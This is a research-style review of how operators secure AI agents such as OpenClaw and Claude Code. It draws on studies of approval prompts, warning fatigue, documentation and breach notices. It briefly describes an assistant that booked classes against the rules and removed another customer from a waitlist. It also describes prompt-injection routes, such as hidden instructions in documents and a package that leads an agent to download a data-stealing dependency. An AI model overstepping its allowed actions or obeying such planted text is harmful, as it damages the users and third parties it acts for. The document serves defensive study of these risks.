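Some people object that strict defaults backfire because operators will turn everything off if a product blocks too much, and end up less safe than with a moderate default. The operator who spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals fits this prediction, as does the applause for Willison's first argument. Fiebig, one of Dietrich's co-authors, gives an example from remote login in the slides *Security is an effect, not a goal*, and a later slide reads "Users will find a way." In the example, before connecting to a server, the user has to apply for a key that arrives by email, get permission to open the email from their current address,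 and get another permission for the server itself. One permission lasts 15 minutes and the other 24 hours.

The usual remedy is an opt-out limited to one folder, one host or one hour, which is meant to let operators finish the task so they have no reason to open everything else. Whether it works depends on where the interruptions come from. An operator who answers 150 prompts a day at ten seconds each spends 25 minutes on them. If 120 of those prompts concern one project folder, an exception for that folder cuts the time to five minutes. If they are spread evenly over 15 folders and services, one exception saves less than two minutes, and the operator has almost as much reason as before to turn the checks off.

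Fiebig's example also shows a danger of time limits. The permissions in it are narrow and temporary, and much of the burden comes from renewing them. An exception that expires after an hour may suit someone who is fixing a fault, but a job that runs every night would need a new exception each time, which would recreate that burden.

Shen and colleagues come closest to testing the reply. Their tool, Multiview, turns individual checks off and on in a copy of the system to find the one that blocks a request. It then tries small changes to who has access, to what, and for which action, and keeps those that grant the least access. The administrator gets a list of possible fixes and what other access each would allow.

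In a test of Multiview, 11 professionals and nine graduate students worked on five real access problems. Multiview reduced the share of insecure fixes from 44.0% to 2.0% and the average time to diagnose a problem by 62%. People who could see a narrow fix rarely chose an insecure one, and because they also finished sooner, an operator in a hurry would have no reason to prefer the broad fix.

However, the study was small, and the tool's own developers ran it. If participants used Multiview for half of their attempts, the percentages would correspond to about 22 insecure fixes out of 50 without it and one out of 50 with it. In a separate test, the tool failed to diagnose 23 of 112 real cases. Each participant also solved a problem once, whereas an agent's operator has to work under a restriction for months.

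None of these studies tested the objection or the reply on agents. UpGuard counted permissions but did not record what operators had tried first, and Zhang and colleagues collected complaints from people who already had a problem. A maker could test both claims by giving some new users a strict default that they can only turn off entirely, and others the same default with the option to make exceptions for single folders and hosts. Many in the first group would turn the protection off if the objection is right, and far fewer in the second group would if the reply is right.

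Until someone runs such a test, the reply is more convincing for coding agents than for household assistants, which may need so many exceptions that operators again find it quickest to turn off the protection.

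## Warnings and approval prompts

Approval prompts make an agent safer only if operators refuse harmful requests. Operators must also approve most other requests for the agent to stay useful. Browser makers have measured people's responses to security warnings on a very large scale. For agents, the main figures come from a company's own study and a browser game, both published by August 2026. In both, people approved many dangerous commands.

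### What a warning asks the operator to know

An operator may see a warning while setting up an agent, while loosening a setting, or just before the agent does something.

| Warning | What the operator has to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| At setup | How they will use the agent later, and whose text it will read | GitHub Copilot CLI's request to trust a folder |
| At a risky setting | What the setting exposes, and whether a narrower change would do | The word "dangerously" in the name of an OpenClaw setting |
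| Before an action | What this command will do on this machine, given what the agent has already changed | Claude Code's request to run a shell command in manual mode |

Operators see setup warnings when they know least about how they will use the agent. Someone who trusts a folder on the first day can't foresee that a colleague will later add to it a document with hidden instructions. A warning shown when the operator changes a setting is better timed, because the operator has a specific purpose in mind and the program can name the protection they are about to remove.

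An operator can read the command in an approval prompt and still may not know what it does. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some model files before running the tests. The download looks like ordinary preparation, but it fetches a second package that steals all the data it can reach. Willison uses the example to question an automatic check, but a person who saw only the command would be no better able to spot the theft.

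### What people do with browser warnings

Browsers warn users about sites that spread malware, phishing sites that imitate others to steal passwords, and certificate errors. A certificate error means the browser can't confirm it has a private connection to the right site. Sometimes an attacker on the network causes the error, but often the cause is a badly configured server.

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) measured how often people bypassed real warnings during ordinary browsing. Their data covered 25.4 million warnings, nearly all from May and June 2013, shown to Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share statistics. The table gives the click-through rate, which is the share of warnings that users bypassed.

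| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People therefore heeded most warnings in five of the six groups. None of these field click-through rates is as high as the one given by Wang and colleagues, who compare agent approvals to browser warnings and write that users click through more than 90% of certificate warnings without reading them. Some earlier laboratory studies did find rates of 90% or more.

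People probably click through warnings more often in laboratories than in the field. Two earlier experiments with a slightly older version of Firefox's certificate warning found click-through rates between 55% and 80%, about twice the field rate. In one of them, more than 40% of the participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In another experiment that Akhawe and Felt review, 53% of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's site, but only 36% of those using their own bank login did.

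### Why the rates differed so much

False alarms explain part of the difference. The list used for the malware and phishing warnings was almost always right, but an earlier study found false certificate warnings on 20% of the thousand most popular secure sites. A person who clicks through a certificate warning may therefore be making a sensible decision, and a high click-through rate doesn't measure how many people would ignore a real attack.

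People also took less care with errors they saw often. The most common certificate error in Chrome made up 56% of certificate warnings, and users clicked through 81.8% of them, compared with 57.4% for expired certificates. Half of the clicks past the most common error came within about 1.7 seconds, while half of those for expired certificates came within 2.7 seconds.

Some of the gap between the browsers came from how often they repeated warnings. Firefox remembered a user's decision to accept a site's certificate, but Chrome asked again on every visit. Suppose a user meets two sites with errors, leaves the first, and visits the second nine times. The same behavior produces two warnings and one bypass in Firefox, a rate of 50%, but ten warnings and nine bypasses in Chrome, a rate of 90%. Chrome also blocked certain important sites, such as PayPal, when their certificates failed. This removed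 warnings that users might well have heeded, and Akhawe and Felt estimate that it could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the two browsers' bypass rates for certificate warnings.

A warning's design also affected how often people clicked through it. Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues showed randomly chosen Chrome users a copy of Firefox's certificate warning (*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, 2014). These users clicked through 56.1% of the warnings they saw, compared with 67.9% for users who saw Chrome's usual warning. Both groups used the same browser, so the copy's wording and layout probably caused the difference of about 12 percentage points. Adding a picture of a policeman, a criminal or a traffic light to Chrome's own warning changed the rate by less than two points.

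A year later, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues tested a more thorough redesign in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015). They replaced the technical wording with a short, plain message, used a bright blue button for leaving the site, and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". People heeded 30.9% of the old warnings. New wording alone raised this only to 32.1%, but new wording and layout together raised it to 58.3%. When Chrome adopted the redesign for everyone, the share rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty was probably not the main reason for the increase.

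The redesign changed people's behavior but taught them little. In a separate survey, respondents read the warning text and chose whether ignoring it while checking email could put malware on their computer or let a hacker read their email. With the new text, 49.2% correctly chose the hacker, about the rate expected from guessing. With the old Chrome text, only 37.7% did.

A browser warning can steer confused people towards leaving the page because leaving is usually safe and rarely inconvenient. An agent's maker could also make "refuse" the bright button, but operators would mostly be refusing commands they needed. Operators may also be harder to steer than the average browser user, since many of them are technically skilled. On Firefox, Linux users clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, against 8.9% for Windows users. Akhawe and Felt suggest that technical skill makes some people more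 willing to take the risk.

### Warnings that fade with repetition

People respond less to something they have seen many times, an effect psychologists call habituation. The brain compares a new warning with its memory of earlier ones and gives it less attention if they match. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed this process over days and weeks, whereas earlier studies had looked at a single session.

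In one experiment, participants saw warnings on each of five working days while a scanner recorded their brain activity and a camera tracked their eyes. Their attention partly recovered overnight but still fell over the week. In another experiment by the same researchers, people installed apps on their own phones for three weeks and received warnings about the apps' permissions. They heeded far fewer warnings by the end.

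Some participants saw warnings that kept changing their appearance, for example by adding a symbol, turning red or growing as they appeared. Their attention fell less, and in the phone experiment they still heeded the warnings at a high rate after three weeks. An agent's maker could copy this with little effort. But people may use an agent for much longer than three weeks, and a coding agent runs far more commands than a phone owner installs apps.

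Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings*, which reports two field experiments and a brain-scanning study, found that people who had grown used to ordinary notifications also paid less attention to security warnings. The effect was smaller when the warnings looked different from the notifications or required a different response. This is a problem for agents that use the same box to request permission for harmless and destructive commands, because each harmless request makes the operator more used to approving.

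### A warning that programmers acted on

Browser warnings mostly urge people to turn back, whereas *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a warning could get programmers to correct a mistake. The researchers built security advice into an encryption library. If a programmer used the library insecurely, for instance by choosing a weak algorithm or a key that was too short, the advice pointed out the mistake and gave hints for a secure version. In a controlled online experiment with 53 participants, 73% of those who received the advice fixed their insecure code.

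The study was small. If about half of the participants received the advice, each of them would account for roughly four percentage points. The participants were also working on a set exercise, with no customer or employer waiting for the result. Still, 73% is a high rate, and the reasons for it seem fairly clear. The advice concerned an actual mistake in the programmer's code and included what to write instead, and the secure version did the same job as the insecure one.

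Agent makers could most easily copy this approach for risky settings. When an operator changes OpenClaw's listening address to reach the agent from a phone, the program could display a warning that the change opens the gateway to other machines, and offer the commands for setting up private remote access, which would still let the operator reach the agent from the phone. The approach would probably work less well for a setting like host command execution, where the safer choice means giving up a capability. Nobody appears to have tested such messages on agent operators.

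### Approval rates and a test with planted commands

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many people may approve by reflex, as Anthropic infers from this figure, but the approval rate can't show it. If 999 out of 1,000 commands are harmless, an operator who reads every one carefully should still approve 99.9% of them.

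Anthropic contrasts this with the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a larger piece of work. Users reject 39% of those plans. A plan describes the user's own task, presumably in terms they can follow, so they can judge it well. The contrast suggests that people read what an agent shows them when they can tell whether it is right. It doesn't show that they would catch an attack in a plan, since they may mostly reject plans that don't match what they wanted.

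Anthropic also ran an experiment, which is much better evidence. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did not run the dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

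This fits earlier work on habituation. In one online experiment that Vance and colleagues review, people saw the same message many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its contents changed. In another, the share who noticed a change fell to a third when the message was shown more often. The close match with Anthropic's figures is probably a coincidence, but all three studies suggest that people pay less attention to messages they see repeatedly.

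Operators may do better than 13.6% in their own work. The testers worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs, and the browser studies suggest that people are more careful when they have something to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in a low figure, because it published the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The people who got through 50 prompts may also have been fast clickers from the start, which could explain some of the decline over a session.

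### Forty thousand plays of an approval game

A developer's website, scalex.dev, offers a timed browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, which the site updated in August 2026, analyses about 409,000 decisions from 40,000 plays. On average, players approved about a third of the threats.

| Type of threat | Example | Approved |
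|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | Deleting every file on the machine | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes | Adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Contacting an unknown address | 33.4% |
| Reaching beyond the task | Reading the file that holds cloud passwords | 35.0% |

Players were good at spotting commands that looked destructive and much worse at spotting ones that quietly stole data. They most often missed *npm run analyze*, which 64.7% approved. This command runs whatever script the project's settings file lists under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside server. The log just above the prompt showed the script's contents, but apparently many players read only the command. Three commands of this kind had a combined miss rate of 52.5%, compared with 28.4% for the other threats that sent data out or ran outside code.

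Players also refused many safe commands. They blocked the deletion of old build files 45% of the time and a switch to a company's internal package server 59% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% approved everything.

Some approval prompts may have no correct answer. Just under half of the players approved a request to read *.zshrc*, a file of personal settings for the command line. Some developers keep passwords in it, so approving the same request can be harmless on one machine and leak passwords on another.

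The game does not give a reliable estimate of the share of threats that operators miss at work. Players had little time, which would have made them careless. But they also knew that some commands were dangerous, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats, so they had good reason to be suspicious. They are not a representative sample of operators, because they chose to play, many of them probably after reading about the game on the technology forum Hacker News. These biases work in different directions, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The comparison between types of threat is more reliable, because the same biases affected all of them.

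Players of the game missed about a third of the threats, while the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed 86%. The commands and settings differed, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole gap to one cause. But players expected a threat every few commands, while the testers had no particular reason to expect one. An operator's ordinary work is much closer to the experiment in that respect.

### One harmful command in a thousand

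Even a fairly good reviewer can let harm through if there are enough prompts. Imagine an operator who answers 100 prompts a day, of which one in 1,000 is harmful. Over 30 days that makes 3,000 prompts and three harmful commands. If the operator misses 34% of them, as players of the game did, they approve about one harmful command a month:

**100 × 30 × 0.001 × 0.34 ≈ 1**

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table keeps the three harmful commands and changes only the share that the operator misses.

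| Miss rate taken from | Share missed | Harmful commands approved in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The game | 34% | 1.0 |
| Anthropic's testers, early in a session | 83% | 2.5 |
| Anthropic's testers, overall | 86% | 2.6 |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | 95% | 2.9 |

The rate of one harmful command in 1,000 is invented, and nobody has published a measured rate. If one command in 100,000 were harmful, an operator with the game's miss rate would approve a harmful command about once every eight years. "Harmful" also covers everything from a lost draft to a stolen password, so approving one harmful command a month would not necessarily cause a serious incident every month.

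The same arithmetic helps explain why people stop reading the prompts. Suppose the operator catches two of the three harmful commands but also refuses 5% of the safe ones, a far lower rate than the players' for the commands above. In a month they refuse about 150 safe commands, so 75 of every 76 refusals only delay the work. The operator learns that refusing is nearly always a mistake, and approving without looking becomes a reasonable habit until a harmful command arrives.

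If the testers' results carry over, cutting the number of prompts would reduce harmful approvals only slightly. Suppose an agent that shows 100 prompts a day stops asking about nine-tenths of the commands, all of them harmless. The operator then sees about ten prompts a day and never reaches the fiftieth, where the testers did worst. At 100 prompts a day, with the testers' early rate for the first half and their late rate for the second, the operator would approve about 2.7 harmful commands a month. At ten a day, the operator would approve about 2.5. The benefit might be larger over a longer period, because someone who sees prompts only occasionally may never form the habit of approving them. No published experiment on agents has lasted long enough to test this.

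### Which agent warnings are likely to work

The browser and programming studies are reasonable evidence that warnings should be rare and specific and should offer a safe way to finish the task. Most Chrome users saw at most one certificate warning a month in 2014, while a coding agent can ask for approval dozens of times during a single task. The evidence for specificity comes mainly from the programming study and from Chrome, where people reacted differently to different certificate errors when the main text named the error. But clear information isn't enough by itself, as the new wording in Chrome's old layout showed. People also rarely look for more information, and Chrome users opened the explanation for only 1.6% of certificate warnings.

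The case for making a warning hard to override is weaker. In the 2014 experiment, 98% of those who took the first step past the copied Firefox warning also took the second, which was a single click. Firefox's real warning had a third step, a separate window with technical details, and about 15% of the people who reached it turned back. Felt and colleagues conclude that an extra step may have to be fairly complex to deter anyone. If an agent asks for approval all day, a complex step would give people a strong incentive to turn the prompts off.

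An ordinary approval prompt does badly by these standards. It appears often, usually looks the same whatever the risk, and offers no safe alternative except not running the command. It names the exact command, but that doesn't help much if the danger is in a script the command starts. Approving takes one click, or none once the operator has saved an "always allow" rule.

Codex's requests to leave its sandbox are more promising because they are rarer, and the operator learns from each one that the agent is trying to go beyond the project folder or use the network. Their frequency depends on the work, though, and a developer whose project downloads something every few minutes would soon treat them like any other request.

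The name of Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option is a clear warning, but it doesn't give users a safer way to avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses permissions. Some of those sessions may run inside a container, where skipping the checks can be reasonable, and the figure doesn't show how many people the name deterred. Still, a frightening name doesn't prevent heavy use when an option saves people so much time.

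OpenClaw's response to an unlisted proxy comes closest to the programming library's advice. Operators see it only when their set-up is wrong, it can name the setting to fill in, and filling in that setting gives them the remote access they wanted. As with Chrome's refusal to open certain sites, operators cannot click through it, because the gateway rejects the connection until they fix the problem.

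## Documentation, training and notices to operators

In 2026, OpenClaw's maintainers and agencies in at least eight countries published advice on running agents safely. Nobody appears to have measured how many operators followed it. Experiments with other systems suggest that telling people about a problem often helps a little, and helps much more when the message is hard to ignore.

### OpenClaw's manual

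In May, OpenClaw kept its security advice on one long page. By October, the maintainers had split it into 17 pages. Four explain the threats, the trust model and the audit command, and nine cover individual subjects such as browser control or stored secrets. The other four are mostly for operators who want to open the gateway to other machines or who suspect a break-in. One of these is a checklist to complete before the gateway accepts outside connections, and it explains how to undo the change.

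The new structure makes it easier to look something up, but a beginner may not know which of the 17 pages matter. The opening page partly solves this by recommending the audit command, which shows where an installation differs from the defaults. In May, OpenClaw also ranked the audit's findings by urgency. Agents that have tools and accept messages from anyone come first, followed by public network exposure. File permissions, plugins and the choice of model come later.

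Some of the advice is easy to follow. For an inbox that several people can send direct messages (DMs) to, the rule is "Never combine shared DMs with broad tool access." A company that shares an agent should give it a dedicated machine and keep it out of personal accounts.

Other advice requires an understanding of web traffic. For operators who put nginx in front of the gateway, the manual shows a good and a bad line of configuration that differ only in the last word. The good line replaces any origin address the visitor supplied with the address that connected to nginx. The bad line keeps the visitor's version and adds the connecting address to it, so a stranger can supply a false address. The bad line is common in general nginx tutorials, so an operator could easily copy it by mistake.

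Operators can paste in OpenClaw's hardened baseline as written, but it disables the tools that many people installed OpenClaw for. The maintainers suggest starting from it and re-enabling tools for trusted agents one at a time. OpenClaw also has sample profiles for individual agents, ranging from full access to no access to files or commands, but operators still have to decide which one suits their use.

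### Guides from the model providers

Model providers write mainly for developers. Anthropic's guide *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends running the agent in a sandbox, container or virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). It also recommends keeping passwords and keys outside that boundary, in a proxy that adds them to the agent's requests, so the agent can use an account without having access to the account's key. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* advises developers to keep untrusted text out of their own instructions to the model and to leave approval prompts on for connected tools.

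Using a proxy is good advice because it still works if the model follows a hidden instruction, but building one takes a programmer. Someone can also install OpenClaw at home and paste in a key from either company without opening these guides. Leaving approvals on is easier but probably protects less, because people often approved dangerous commands in the tests described earlier.

### What governments told operators in 2026

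In its *Warning* (2026), issued on February 2, the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium urged organisations to update OpenClaw because of CVE-2026-25253, a flaw that let a malicious web page take over an agent. It also advised them to watch for intrusions, since an update doesn't undo an earlier break-in. Later Belgian warnings about other flaws repeat both recommendations. These notices deal with flawed code and don't tell operators which settings to use.

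Chinese agencies also gave advice about settings. On March 10, the national computer emergency centre warned that OpenClaw's default security was relatively weak, according to TechNode's *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw* (2026). The next day, a vulnerability database under the industry ministry issued "six dos and six don'ts". They include using official updates, strictly limiting internet exposure and granting as little access as possible, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026).

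The ministry's advice varied by use. According to Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!*, offices should put the agent on a separate part of the network and keep full logs. Developers should preferably run it in a virtual machine or sandbox, without administrator rights, and require a person to approve important operations.

On March 22, the emergency centre and an industry association added guidelines for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). ChainCatcher's *The National Internet Emergency Center and others released the OpenClaw Security Usage* gives the advice for ordinary users, which is to install the agent on a separate device, or in a virtual machine or container, and keep private data out of it. Many owners will probably ignore the last recommendation, because a household assistant can't do much with mail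 or calendars without seeing private data.

Chinese universities turned such advice into instructions. The University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' checklist, *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, gives readers a command to run. It tells them to change the listening address if the output contains "0.0.0.0:18789", and also to set a random login token of at least 32 characters. The checklist claims that OpenClaw has no login by default, which conflicts with the current manual, though it may describe an old release. Shanghai Jian Qiao University's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示* claims that older versions listened on 0.0.0.0 by default, but the January code history does little to support this. The check for that address works whichever account of the defaults is correct.

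The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is the broadest guidance. It has separate sections on designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, and each names its intended readers. The section on operating agents makes 37 recommendations. Some are simple, such as requiring human approval before an agent deletes critical records, but others are far beyond what a small organisation could do, such as making the agent prove cryptographically that it is running unmodified code. The only line on staff training recommends building "AI literacy".

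The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. People can't always judge the risk beforehand. Most people would call booking a gym class low-risk, but GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that booked classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian agency repeated its guidance in August after this incident.

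The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, released in May 2026, covers a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. The standard makes logins optional and can't enforce its own security advice. Developers can therefore set up a server quickly without understanding the risks. In the agency's example, someone deploys an unrestricted server for weather information and later reuses it for sensitive data.

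The agency's nine recommendations include choosing maintained software, scanning the local network for servers without a login, signing messages and checking every tool's inputs. To follow much of this advice, each organisation has to add protections that the standard could have required from the start.

IMDA, Singapore's media and telecoms regulator, published a worked example, *Case Study* (2026), on May 14. Two weeks later, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore drew attention to it in its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026).

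### Which advice a beginner can follow

| Advice | Source | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Install the latest version | Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium | Running an update |
| Use a separate device | ChainCatcher | A spare computer, but little technical skill |
| Check the listening address | UCAS | Running one command and recognising one line of output |
| Apply the hardened baseline | OpenClaw | Editing a file and accepting an agent without command or file tools |
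| Set up a proxy correctly | OpenClaw | Knowing how a proxy reports a visitor's address |
| Limit each tool's access to the system | NSA | Experience with operating-system security |
| Sign messages between agents and tools | NSA | Changing the software |

A beginner could manage the first three rows and perhaps the fourth. Updating and checking the address deal with known flaws and accidental exposure, but neither stops a hidden instruction in an email. A separate device limits the damage from such an instruction, as long as the agent has no access to important accounts.

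Even with simple advice, some operators drop out at every stage. They have to hear about it, read it, decide to act and then make the right change. If 60% got through each stage, only 13% would end up protected.

Scanning the same addresses before and after March 10, in China and elsewhere, would be more informative about the effect of the March warnings than comparing total counts of exposed agents, which would not show how many people followed them. The Shanghai notice cites more than 340,000 exposed instances worldwide, far above the February totals, but the warnings may still have worked, because adoption was growing and scanners count in different ways. Owners shut down or fix many machines without any warning, so exposure at the scanned addresses would probably fall everywhere. A faster fall in China than elsewhere would suggest that the warnings helped, although Chinese hosting companies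 may have acted at the same time.

### Official manuals and forum answers

In *You Get Where You're Looking For* (2016), Acar, Backes and colleagues tested whether official documentation leads to safer work. They gave 54 Android developers limited time to complete programming tasks that involved security and privacy. Some developers could use only the official documentation, some only books, some only the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and the rest any source they liked.

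Developers who used only Stack Overflow wrote significantly less secure code than those who used only the official documentation or only books, but they produced more working code than the documentation group. Of the 139 Stack Overflow threads that participants opened, only 17% contained secure code.

This helps explain why operators prefer forum answers. They might use a manual instead if it gave a complete, working answer that is also secure. OpenClaw's ready-to-paste configurations do this for a locked-down agent. Operators who want to reach an agent from a phone need equally complete instructions for that, or they will get them from a forum.

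Knowledge doesn't always prevent mistakes either. For *"I Have No Idea What I'm Doing"* (2017), Krombholz, Mayer and colleagues asked 28 technically knowledgeable people to set up HTTPS, the encrypted connection that websites use. Many produced weak configurations. The researchers also interviewed seven security auditors, whose experience matched these results, and concluded that the process was too complicated even for skilled people and that servers should be more secure by default.

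Both studies are small, and participants worked on assigned tasks rather than systems they owned. Still, their mistakes resemble those that agent operators can make. Securing a gateway open to the internet can involve a proxy, a certificate, a login and a firewall, and a mistake in one can undo the protection from the others.

### Phishing training in a large health organisation

The largest recent test of security training is *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), by Ho, Mirian and colleagues. Over eight months, they sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a large US health organisation. They randomly assigned employees to see either training material or, in the control group, only an error page if they fell for a message.

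Training lowered the failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points on average. Failure rates varied far more with the content of the message, from under 2% for one campaign to about 31% for another. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

Most people spent a minute or less on the training page, so they may have read too little to learn much. Those who completed an interactive version were about 19% less likely to fail later tests. But employees chose whether to finish it, and careful people may have been more likely to finish.

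The results apply more directly to approval prompts than to configuration. Both phishing messages and approval prompts interrupt people and require a quick judgement about something that may be hostile. A company should expect very little from a yearly course meant to help staff notice dangerous commands. Training could plausibly work better for configuration, which is slower and lets the operator keep a checklist open, but Ho and colleagues didn't test that.

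### Emails to owners of vulnerable systems

A notice about a particular machine is more specific than a course or a public warning. In 2014, the Heartbleed flaw let attackers read the memory of many web servers. About three weeks after its disclosure, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues emailed the contacts for half of a group of networks that were still vulnerable (*The Matter of Heartbleed*, 2014). By the time they emailed the other half, 39.5% of the first group had begun patching, compared with 26.8% of the second. The email therefore raised the rate by almost half, but most recipients still had not begun patching.

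In *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues tested different kinds of notices about security problems, including exposed industrial control systems. Detailed messages sent directly to the network's listed contact worked best, but most contacts took no action, and reminders didn't help.

The sender of a notice and the reason it gives can make a large difference to whether operators act on it. In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2021), Maass, Stöver and colleagues contacted owners of websites whose visitor-tracking settings could put them in breach of privacy law. Of the owners contacted, 56.6% fixed the problem, compared with 9.2% of those not contacted. The rate was 76.3% among owners who were sent a letter from legal researchers about compliance, and 33.9% among those who were sent an email from computer scientists about privacy.

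That letter differed from the email in medium, sender and message, so the gap between them can't be attributed to any one of these. The problem was also probably easier to fix than an exposed agent, and the owners could face legal trouble. A private operator who exposes only their own files might have less reason to respond.

When an agent runs on a rented server, researchers usually can't email its operator directly, because the public contact for the server's address is the hosting company. The host knows who the customer is. Alibaba Cloud tried to warn its customers in *Your OpenClaw might be compromised! Secure it now*, but the notice gives no figures on how they responded.

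### Email against quarantine

A hosting company or internet provider can also cut off a customer until the problem is fixed. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) worked with a medium-sized European internet provider to compare this with emailing customers whose cameras, storage drives and other devices were infected with Mirai.

The experiment ran from November 2017 to April 2018:

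1. An organisation that tracks infected machines reported a customer's address to the provider.
2. The researchers randomly assigned the customer to quarantine, email only, or no notice for 14 days.
3. The provider blocked quarantined customers from all but 41 internet domains, including virus tools, webmail and online banking. Any attempt to browse elsewhere led to a page with cleaning instructions, which the customer also received by email.
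4. The customer could get out at once by filling in a form about what they had done. The provider had no way of checking the answer.
5. The researchers watched for signs of infection and counted customers as clean only if no sign reappeared in the 21 days after the 14-day test.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 5 days | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 43 | 60% | 74% | 66 hours |
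| Email only | 40 | 55% | 77% | 74 hours |
| Quarantine and email | 40 | 88% | 92% | 26 hours |

Email made no detectable difference, while quarantine produced a faster and more complete clean-up. But the groups were small, and chance could plausibly explain the gap after 14 days, when about three quarantined customers were still infected, compared with nine in the email group. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the gap after five days, so the experiment is stronger evidence that quarantine speeds up cleaning than that it eventually cleans more devices.

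The emails may have failed partly because some customers missed them. In later interviews, only 6 of 16 customers in the email group remembered reading the message, compared with all 18 quarantined customers who had received the same instructions.

Restarting a device usually removes Mirai, so the rate was probably high even without a notice because many owners cleaned their devices by accident when they switched them off. Çetin and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation for why most devices then stayed clean. In their laboratory, most restarted devices caught Mirai again within an hour, one in under two minutes. Yet only 5 of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the experiment had another infection in the following five months.

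Quarantined customers often succeeded without understanding the problem. About a third said they had run a virus scanner, which does nothing for an infected camera. But about 40% said they had disconnected a device, compared with 7.5% in the email group. Customers who were confident about computer security did no better than those who weren't. Clearer instructions had no measurable effect either. Of the quarantined customers who received the provider's older, more technical notice before the experiment, 88% succeeded, close to the 92% with the improved version.

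In *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications*, Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues (2021) studied how 177 customers in a similar randomised trial responded to the instructions. Of those notified, 92% reported taking at least one of the five recommended steps, but only 24% took all five. Following all five raised the chance of a successful clean-up by 32%. But receiving the notice had a stronger effect than the number of steps followed, which suggests many people found their own way to fix the problem.

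Quarantine blocks the device, shows the owner a message they can't miss, and gives them a strong reason to act. These experiments can't show how much each part contributed. The block also stops an infected camera from attacking other people's machines even if the owner never cleans it, a benefit the table leaves out.

Quarantine also has drawbacks. About half of the quarantined customers in the experiment called the help desk, and four of the 40 complained that they couldn't work. Internet providers pay for that support, while much of the benefit goes to the victims of attacks. For this reason, Çetin and colleagues doubt that the method will spread widely.

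### Quarantine for an exposed agent

An exposed agent is more like a badly configured server than an infected camera. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (2019) tested quarantine on home internet customers running open servers that attackers could use to flood other sites with traffic. Of the quarantined customers, 87% fixed the problem, compared with 76% of those who got only an email and over half of those who were not notified. Email did better here than in the Mirai experiment, and many servers again disappeared even when their owners were not notified, because they were online only briefly.

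A cloud company could use a milder version for agents. It could block incoming connections to an agent's control page, email the customer, and lift the block once the customer confirms that the gateway requires a login. The agent could still reach its model provider and most chat services, so the customer would lose only remote access to the control page. Since three hosting companies had most of the exposed addresses that Hunt.io looked up, a few companies could protect many agents.

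Nobody seems to have tried this and published the result. It would be hard to do well, because about half of the exposed gateways answered on ordinary website ports, where a careless block could take down the customer's website too. Owners whose gateways already have a working login would be annoyed at being blocked. Blocking would also do nothing about hidden instructions.

A host could test the method with little risk by randomly choosing which affected customers to email and which to both email and block. The test would also need a group that gets no immediate notice, as in the Mirai experiment. Without that group, the experiment's 77% cleanup rate among emailed customers would have made the emails look effective.

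### What education can do that a default cannot

A default helps only while the operator can work within it. When they need something it doesn't allow, such as remote access or a connection to a company's customer records, a good manual can show them how to get it safely. Instructions are probably most useful at this point, because the operator has a task to finish and is looking for them.

Notices can also reach operators whom a new default misses, such as those with existing installations when a maker changes a setting only for new ones. Judging by the response to Heartbleed notices, an email won't persuade most of them, but it takes so little effort to send that even a modest improvement is worthwhile.

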